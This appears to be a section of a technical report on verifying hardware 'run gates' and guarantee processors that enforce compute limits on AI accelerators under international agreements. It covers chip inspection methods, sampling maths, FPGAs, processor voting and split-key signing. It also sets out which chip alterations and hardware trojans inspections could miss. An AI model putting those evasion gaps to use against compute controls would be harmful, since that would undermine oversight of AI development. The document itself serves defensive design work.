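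Suppose a buffer carries `enable` to the accelerator's clock, and someone replaces it with an inverter. The accelerator now runs when the budget is empty and stops when a licence arrives. Inspectors may miss this under a microscope, but they would find it immediately by testing the chip with an empty budget, so they should use both methods.

Designers can also remove the look-alikes in advance. Dorschel and colleagues set their design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five 28-nanometre pairs. The chip grew by 0.013%, and the penalties in timing and power were below 0.05%. A saboteur could still insert one of the banned cells, but no permitted cell would look like it. The makers of a governance chip have little reason not to do the same, because the penalties are so small and they would have to examine the library only once.

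### X-rays

X-rays pass through a whole chip, but no existing lens focuses them well enough to show single transistors. Ptychography computes the image instead. A machine moves the chip through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the last, and a detector records how the chip scatters the beam at each step. Because the spots overlap, a program can work out the one structure that would produce all the recorded patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

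The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and its partners achieved the record resolution of 4 nanometres on a modern commercial chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) gives the scan time as 40 hours. The researchers destroyed this chip by using an ion beam to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, although the article describes the technique as non-destructive.

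Laminography, which tilts the chip as it turns, can scan a flat chip without cutting out a piece. In *Chip Scan* (2020), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues used it on a 16-nanometre chip. They scanned a square 300 micrometres wide at a resolution of 500 nanometres in 30 hours, then a circle 40 micrometres wide at 19 nanometres in 60 hours. To test whether the images could expose a change, they put a false piece of wiring into the layout file, and their software found the mismatch automatically.

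A run gate made on that process would probably fit inside the 40-micrometre circle, so one scan could cover it in two and a half days. At the same speed, a square millimetre would take more than five years. Holler and colleagues predicted that brighter X-ray sources and better optics would make it possible to scan a square millimetre at 50-nanometre resolution in under 30 hours. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025) still puts ptychography at tens of hours to days per scan, with large improvements expected at recently upgraded facilities. The microscope it describes uses a lens and imaged part of a chip at 50-nanometre resolution within minutes. That resolution is fine enough for the thicker wires in a modern accelerator but not for the finest ones.

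All these high-resolution scans used a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* says that synchrotron imaging is expensive but comparable in cost to transmission electron microscopy. Laboratory machines are more convenient but much less precise. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial ones typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. The laboratory setup described in that paper can image 160-nanometre features, which took about 240 hours with an earlier detector.

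X-ray inspection is also less harmless than the term "non-destructive" suggests. In *BeST* (2026), researchers exposed the silicon of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller and thinned it from the back before scanning a region of it. Inspectors would have to remove a governance chip from any tamper-proof enclosure, and strong X-rays can themselves damage a chip. The practical advantage of X-rays is that inspectors can scan the same chip again, or let the other side's experts repeat the scan, which is impossible after the layers have been polished away.

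Ptychography mainly shows shapes and densities, so it could miss a change in doping. Holler and colleagues suggest that the same microscope could detect the doping elements from the X-rays they emit when the beam hits them. The more serious problem is that the scan misses everything outside the scanned area, so even a perfect image of the run gate would not reveal a second path to the accelerator's clock a millimetre away.

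### Infrared light and electrical fingerprints

Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above roughly 1,000 nanometres. Bellemare cites a technique by the hardware engineer Andrew Huang that uses this light to verify a chip. The inspector looks through the back of the silicon, which the chip's package must leave visible. The chip can stay in working order.

The drawback of infrared inspection is its limited resolution. An ordinary microscope cannot separate details much smaller than half the wavelength of the light, or about 500 nanometres in this case, and several gates made on a modern process fit into a spot that wide. Infrared inspection should reveal a memory of the wrong size or a large block of logic that is not in the layout, but it would miss a single replaced gate on a modern chip. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to build optical markers into the cells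 so that an infrared microscope can tell the cell types apart, but the foundry would have to adopt them.

Inspectors can also compare electrical fingerprints, which are measurements such as power consumption, signal delay or radio emissions taken while a chip runs a fixed test. An added circuit draws some power and may slow the wires it touches. But transistors vary from chip to chip, and this variation hides small changes. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) states that such measurements typically cannot detect trojans more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design.

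By that rule, a trojan in an accelerator with a billion gates could have 100,000 gates and remain hidden. In a separate governance chip with 100,000 gates, a hidden trojan could have only 10 to 100, which is another reason to keep the governance chip small. But a replaced gate adds no circuitry, and a dormant trojan uses very little power until it is triggered. The same paper warns against relying on detection circuits inside the chip, because a foundry that alters the design can alter those circuits too.

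| Method | Condition of the chip afterwards | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back | Destroyed | Rerouted wires, look-alike cells, altered doping |
| Electron microscope, every layer | Destroyed | Some look-alike cells, altered doping |
| X-ray ptychography | Unpackaged, often thinned or cut | Anything outside a small area, altered doping |
| Infrared | Working | Individual gates on a modern process |
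| Electrical fingerprint | Working | Small or dormant circuits, replaced gates |

Because the last two methods leave the chip working, inspectors could apply them to every chip and examine only a sample under the microscope. Dorschel and colleagues recommend a similar order, with routine electrical tests complementing imaging but not replacing it.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction p of the chips carry a change, and inspection always detects it. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore:

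1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of detecting the change, n has to be about 3/p. If inspection detects the change in an altered chip only with probability d, the chance of finding it in any one chip is pd, so pd replaces p in the formula. The table's second case uses d = 0.5, the share of replaced working cells that the 2023 team found at 28 nanometres.

| Chips altered | Chips to inspect if detection is certain | Chips to inspect if d = 0.5 |
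|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If a state altered 10,000 of its million accelerators, or 1%, to ignore the run gate, inspectors would need to check 299 chips to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If it altered only 1,000, they would need to check 2,995. X-ray scans of the run gate alone would take 60 hours per chip, so checking that many would occupy one machine for more than 20 years.

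A change to the masks is much easier to catch because every chip made from them carries it, so p is 1. Inspecting one chip is enough if detection is certain, and inspecting five is enough if d is 0.5. With so few chips, inspectors can spend weeks on each and examine every layer. To alter only some of the chips, a cheat would need a second set of masks, a way to modify individual chips, or a supply of counterfeits to swap in later. Each of these takes more work than changing the original masks, and the risk of discovery grows with each altered chip.

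The calculation with d assumes that misses on different chips are independent. This is reasonable for dust, which lands in different places, but wrong for look-alike cells. A microscope that cannot distinguish an XOR from an XNOR on one chip cannot do so on any other, so d is zero and no sample is large enough. Inspectors would gain more from using a second method on a few chips than from using the same method on thousands.

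### Choosing the sample

The formula also assumes a random sample. If the manufacturer chooses the chips, it can hand over clean ones. If one state chooses, the other may suspect it of collecting samples of technology it wants to copy. The two states can avoid both problems by choosing the chips jointly. Each state picks a secret number and gives the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. They then reveal the numbers and use the sum to select serial numbers from a list, so neither can steer the result.

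That list has to include every chip, since inspectors will never select one that isn't on it. They also have to choose from chips already in use, because an operator could pass an inspection at the warehouse and install counterfeits afterwards. If a selected chip is lost or broken, the agreement should probably count that as a failed inspection. Otherwise an operator could deliberately lose or break any chip it didn't want inspected.

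Inspection destroys the sampled chips, so a clean sample supports only a statistical claim about the chips that stay in use. The cost depends on where the run gate is. If it is inside an accelerator that costs, say, $30,000, inspecting a sample of 2,995 destroys about $90 million of hardware, and thorough imaging reveals Nvidia's design to the inspectors. A separate governance chip might cost a few dollars and contain nothing secret except its keys, but an operator could replace it more easily, so inspectors would also have to examine its connection to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne note that FPGAs might be easier to inspect because their structure is more uniform.

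### What the chip is compared with

Dorschel and colleagues assume the layout can be trusted and exclude compromised design tools from their analysis. Inspectors of a governance chip can't assume this, so they have to use the exact layout file that both states checked before tape-out and confirm its fingerprint, instead of accepting a copy from the manufacturer on the day of the inspection.

Even with the right file, inspectors need to know what each cell should look like. The layouts in the 2023 dataset give only an outline and an anonymous label for each cell, so the software learns what each type looks like from the chip itself. The 2023 method used the first example it found, and the 2026 method averages 50. If a foundry altered every copy of one cell type in the same way, the copies would all match and the software would report nothing. With only two or three examples of a rare cell,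 there is little to average, so a person has to check them.

Dorschel and colleagues point out that a designer with access to the foundry's detailed files could take the via positions from those instead. This would expose an altered cell type if the files describe the cells accurately. Inspectors could test the files' accuracy by buying an unrelated chip made with the same library, since the foundry would have to alter that customer's chip too to keep the deception consistent.

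Some laboratories compare a suspect chip with a "golden" chip that they believe to be clean. This can find a few altered chips in a good batch, but it can't reveal a change to the masks, because the golden chip has the same change. Electrical fingerprints have the same limitation if inspectors take their reference measurements from chips in the same production run.

Inspectors could rely less on the layout by reconstructing the netlist from the images. Holler and colleagues describe their extraction of one metal layer as a first step towards this. For a circuit as small as the run gate, engineers could then prove directly that u + b = g holds for what they found in the silicon. They would still have to trust the images and the description of each cell, but a fault that a design tool had hidden in the layout would make the proof fail.

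## Designs that rely on fewer trusted tools and factories

Inspecting finished chips does not help if a design tool made the layout itself wrong. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing an architecture in which one bad tool or factory does less harm. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to raise trust in a guarantee processor, and each one removes something from the trusted base and adds something else:

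| Option | What leaves the trusted base | What enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the design and compare it with scans of random chips | The designer's word; the foundry, for changes a scan can show | The reviewers, the imaging and the layout file |
| Run the logic on an FPGA | The foundry, for changes aimed at one part of the logic | The FPGA's fixed circuits, its configuration tools and whoever can load a new configuration |
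| Let processors from several manufacturers vote | Any single manufacturer | The voting circuit and everything the processors share |

### Published designs

Publishing the Verilog lets each state repeat the proofs itself. Bellemare treats trust in a chip's design and trust that the factory followed it as separate assumptions. Neither fully covers the toolchain, which comes between design and factory.

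A scan shows a chip's shapes, which someone still has to match to the Verilog. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open research problem. Inspectors could rerun the design tools and compare the results, but the tools may produce a different layout each time, and rerunning them for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A run gate would need only one ordinary computer. Its makers should still publish the final netlist, the gate descriptions and the layout so that others can check every step.

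OpenTitan, which Petrie and Aarne mention as a possible starting point, shows how much of this is possible in a commercial product. It is an open design for a root of trust, a small security circuit that checks a computer's firmware at start-up and protects its keys. Google and several partners announced the project in 2019, and in early 2025 Google said that Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, was making production chips. The Verilog, the tests and much of the firmware are public, including the design of the Ibex processor and the second copy of it used to detect faults.

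Making a system open-source seems to attract useful attack testing. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes.

OpenTitan's public files leave out some parts that depend on the foundry, such as the flash memory and the analogue circuits, so outsiders can review the logic but can't rebuild the complete layout. OpenTitan is good evidence that a company can sell a security chip with published logic, but weaker evidence that a rival state could verify one. Baker and colleagues add that an open root of trust could be a decoy if the rest of the chip works without it, so inspectors also have to check what it controls.

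### FPGAs

A foundry can work out which flip-flops hold `budget` in an ordinary governance chip, but when it makes an FPGA, it produces thousands of identical blocks, and somebody else decides later which of them will become the run gate. Petrie and Aarne add that users can load different configurations with equivalent logic, which would make many hardware trojans impractical. For example, if a trojan corrupts one particular flip-flop out of 100,000 and every device places its 64 budget bits at random, the trojan will hit a budget bit in about 0.06% of devices.

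Some parts can't move. Every configuration passes through the same loading circuit, and `enable` has to leave through a pin connected to the accelerator. A trojan behind that pin would work wherever the run gate was placed. A trojan in the loading circuit could be worse, because it could alter the configuration as it loads.

A state would also have to trust the configuration tools, including the part of Vivado that Cosgrove and colleagues found to produce wrong circuits. In principle anyone can audit the configuration file, but FPGA makers generally keep its format secret. Volunteers have worked out the format for some FPGAs, including a family of small ones from Lattice, and open-source programs can turn configuration files for these FPGAs back into circuits. A state could then prove u + b = g on the recovered circuit instead of trusting the configuration tools. It would still have to trust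 the volunteers' description of the format and the FPGA itself.

An FPGA also makes the run gate easier to replace. The states could repair a design error without making new chips, but an attacker who loaded a different configuration file could hold `enable` high permanently. The FPGA therefore has to check a signature on each new configuration, using a circuit that its manufacturer designed.

### Voting and shared causes

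Petrie and Aarne's remaining option is to run the same instructions on processors from different manufacturers and compare the outputs. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) cites a similar design already used in the Boeing 777, whose flight computer repeats calculations on three processors and takes a majority vote.

Suppose each of three run gates has a probability q of giving the wrong `enable`, and their failures are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two fail, which has probability 3q²(1 − q), or if all three fail, which has probability q³. The total is:

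3q² − 2q³

If q is 0.01, this comes to about 0.0003, so three run gates fail about 34 times less often than one. If the same synthesis tool produced all three netlists, with a 0.001 probability of putting the same fault in each, the total rises to about 0.0013, more than three-quarters of it from the tool.

| Arrangement, with q = 0.01 | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| One run gate, ignoring the tool | 0.01 |
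| Three run gates, no shared cause | 0.0003 |
| Three run gates, shared tool | 0.0013 |
| Five run gates, shared tool | 0.0010 |
| Three run gates, shared tool, and a check that catches nine in ten of its faults | 0.0004 |

Two more processors hardly help, because the shared fault outvotes any number of honest ones. An equivalence check on the netlists helps much more.

Using different tools and design teams reduces this risk, but engineers can't assume that the remaining failures are independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In a million random tests, the average program failed about 0.07% of the time, and six never failed.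 But in 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and in two tests eight did.

For three of these programs picked at random, two or more failed on the same test in about 37 tests per million. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in about 1.5 tests per million. Voting therefore made failures about 19 times rarer than with a single program, which is useful, but independence would have made them more than 450 times rarer. Some programmers made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Others made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

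These were student programs from the 1980s, so the exact ratio is weak evidence about chips. But a similar pattern seems to appear in other software. Different teams built Vivado, Quartus and the C compiler tcc, and testers found sign-extension errors in all three.

Diversity also conflicts with having everybody review one published design. Three processors built from one Verilog file share its mistakes, but three separate designs each get less scrutiny. For the run gate, the best compromise is probably to use a single proven Verilog file with different synthesis tools and foundries, because diversity is most useful in the steps that no proof covers. Voting among the processors cannot correct an error in the specification, such as letting an operator save up unused cycles.

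The voting circuit is a small addition to the trusted base. It needs only three AND gates and two OR gates, and inspectors can test all eight combinations of inputs. Choosing the rule is harder, because the two states fear opposite errors. With three independent processors, each with a 0.01 chance of being wrong in the direction concerned, the results are:

| The accelerator runs if | Wrongly runs | Wrongly stops |
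|---|---|---|
| At least one processor allows it | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| At least two allow it | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| All three allow it | 0.000001 | 0.03 |

A majority vote treats the two fears equally, but it is more likely to be wrong if one processor is sabotaged. If one processor always votes the wrong way, the majority is wrong whenever either of the others fails. The probability of that is 2q − q², or about 0.02, twice the risk with one honest processor. If each rival supplies one processor, the supplier of the third decides every dispute between them. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using more manufacturers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator.

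### Splitting a secret between chips

Voting doesn't protect a secret key. If three processors each hold a copy, a thief can steal it from whichever has the weakest protection. Mavroudis and colleagues built Myst, a system that avoids this by never putting the whole key in one chip.

Each chip in a group generates a secret random number. The private key is the sum of these numbers, but no chip calculates that sum. For example, if there are three chips and the key is only the last two digits of the sum, the numbers 71, 88 and 83 add up to 242 and give a key of 42. A thief who knows 71 and 88 still knows nothing about the key, because the missing number could be anything from 0 to 99. Myst uses numbers of about 256 bits.

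Each chip calculates a public value from its secret number, and the sum of these values is the group's public key. To sign a message, each chip produces a partial signature, and an outside computer adds these together. During setup, a malicious chip could wait for the others' public values and then choose its own so that the total matched a key it already knew. To prevent this, Mavroudis and colleagues require every chip to send a cryptographic fingerprint of its value first and reveal the value only after receiving the other chips' fingerprints.

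The private key stays safe if at least one chip in the group is uncompromised, even if the others work together and with the circuit that passes messages between them. If each chip has an independent 0.01 chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. The group also tolerates a chip with a poor random number generator, since one good random number is enough to make the sum unpredictable. Researchers cited by Mavroudis and colleagues broke 184 keys on Taiwanese identity cards whose generators had malfunctioned.

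The prototype contained 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, and each chip in a group came from a different manufacturer. Decrypting a message took 119 milliseconds and signing one took 517, less than 1% slower than with a single chip. Creating a key took about 300 milliseconds longer than on a single chip. Together, the 40 groups could sign 77 messages a second. Mavroudis and colleagues do not give a price but say the cost grows in proportion to the number of chips in a group.

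In Myst, a single chip can still stop its group from signing by refusing to take part. The system can instead accept signatures from a subset of the group, but then an attacker needs to compromise fewer chips to steal the key. The chips also share possible causes of failure. They all run the same program, and Mavroudis and colleagues assume that its author and the operator who chooses the chips are trustworthy. If one company designed all the chips, Myst protects only against changes made during manufacture. A synthesis tool that several designers use would be another shared cause of failure.

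Myst would suit the key that signs licences for the run gate. Each state could supply one of the chips, and neither could issue a licence alone. A guarantee processor could protect its own signing key in the same way. But Myst does not protect the run gate itself, which needs only a public key to check a licence. Protecting the signing key does not help if the gate fails to enforce its budget.

### Small, slow chips on older processes

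A separate run gate does not need an advanced manufacturing process. If it used an old one, its toolchain could be entirely open and more factories could make it. The United States and China both have foundries that work at 130 nanometres or above, so each could make the same design at home. Masks for these processes are also far cheaper, which makes it easier to replace a faulty version.

Larger gates are also easier to inspect, as the 2023 search for replaced cells showed. In SkyWater's open 130-nanometre library, the most commonly used gates are 2.7 micrometres high, about five times the size of the smallest detail an infrared microscope can resolve. Inspectors might be able to see individual gates without destroying the chip, although they couldn't see everything inside them.

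A slow clock also protects against errors in timing models. At 100 megahertz, a cycle lasts 10,000 picoseconds. If the subtractor is predicted to take 3,000 picoseconds, it can take three times that long and still finish on time. The earlier example at 1.5 gigahertz had a margin of only about 13%. One tick of the slow clock would cover 15 accelerator cycles, so the run gate could count blocks of 15. The run gate would have to supply or measure the accelerator's clock, or an owner could speed up the accelerator without using the budget any faster.

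Petrie and Aarne would ideally like the full guarantee processor to encrypt network traffic at 800 gigabits a second, or 6.25 billion 128-bit blocks a second. At 100 megahertz, that would take 63 encryption circuits, each finishing a block every clock cycle.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor could instead control separate encryption hardware, so that a small, slow chip applies the rules while a fast one handles the data. But the fast chip would need the encryption keys, so it would still have to be trusted to maintain secrecy. Petrie and Aarne warn that with AES-GCM, an encryption method that requires a new number for every message, reusing a number even once could expose a secret key. A trojan in the fast chip could cause such a reuse. The slow chip could choose the numbers and check that outgoing messages use them, but it would also have to check for other ways the fast chip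 could leak a key.

### Separate verification hardware

Baker and colleagues say that, of six possible layers of verification, security features inside AI accelerators could reveal the most about what a chip has computed, but they also describe severe security problems with these features. In their view, the maker of a chip that both runs AI and checks it has to choose between security and performance. Fixing a security flaw might delay a profitable accelerator or make it slower. The record so far is poor. A graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020 despite its high security certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust.

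Engineers can repair some flaws with new firmware, but usually not those in the hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable design flaws that let owners get around them. They calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantees would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, and a serious flaw could mean repeating much of that process.

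Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this objection is strongest for complex mechanisms and that a long effort might overcome the problems. The run gate is simple enough to prove correct, but inside an accelerator it also depends on the clock network, the test port, the fuses and the circuit that checks licences. A flaw in any of these could defeat the gate, so a proof of the gate alone is not a good answer to their argument.

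Two of the other layers consist of separate devices that monitor the accelerators, and Baker and colleagues expect these to avoid the worst of these security problems. They count flexHEG among such devices, so their criticism applies to a guarantee processor built into Nvidia's silicon but not to one on a separate chip. A separate device can have its own designers, tools and foundry, and securing it doesn't require reducing the accelerator's performance. The states can add it to existing accelerators and replace it if they find a flaw. It can also be small enough for both states to check its netlist.

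Separation can reduce the need for both sides to trust the same toolchain. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", in which the inspecting state supplies and operates the computers that analyse the evidence, while the inspected state controls what information leaves the building. The inspectors can use chips from suppliers they trust, and the inspected state doesn't have to trust those chips because a hidden transmitter is of little use if no signal can get out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

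The same precaution does not work for a run gate, because the gate's output has to reach the accelerator. A compromised tool could therefore make the gate shut down a rival's data centre. A device that only observes avoids this risk but can't stop a violation. Baker and colleagues mention a middle option in which the inspected state issues its own licences and the inspectors can see every licence but can't refuse any.

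Separate devices have their own weaknesses. Baker and colleagues concede that dedicated security hardware also has a poor record, and that external measurements are less precise, so a small amount of undeclared computing could escape notice. Full coverage might require millions of devices, and if they all come from one set of masks, a toolchain error affects all of them. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker can disconnect an added device more easily than a circuit inside the accelerator, or divert some accelerators before the device is fitted. A built-in processor can't be left out this way because it is made from the same masks as the accelerator.

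The accelerator's own design tools are also a risk. A separate run gate can correctly set `enable` to low, but a circuit built with those tools still has to respond to the signal inside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's "interlock" design avoids this risk by making all data and instructions pass through the guarantee hardware, which can then cut off the accelerator's data without relying on anything inside the accelerator.

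However, the interlock has to be much faster than a simple run gate. The connection between an H100 and its memory carries about 3 terabytes a second, while the connection to the wider network carries 128 gigabytes a second. An interlock on the slower connection is easier to build and check, but it can't monitor what accelerators exchange over faster links behind it. Monitoring that traffic requires an interlock closer to the accelerator, where Baker and colleagues say the hardware is proprietary and very difficult to modify. An interlock there would probably need an advanced process and the same commercial design tools as the accelerator, and its netlist would be much harder for two states to check.
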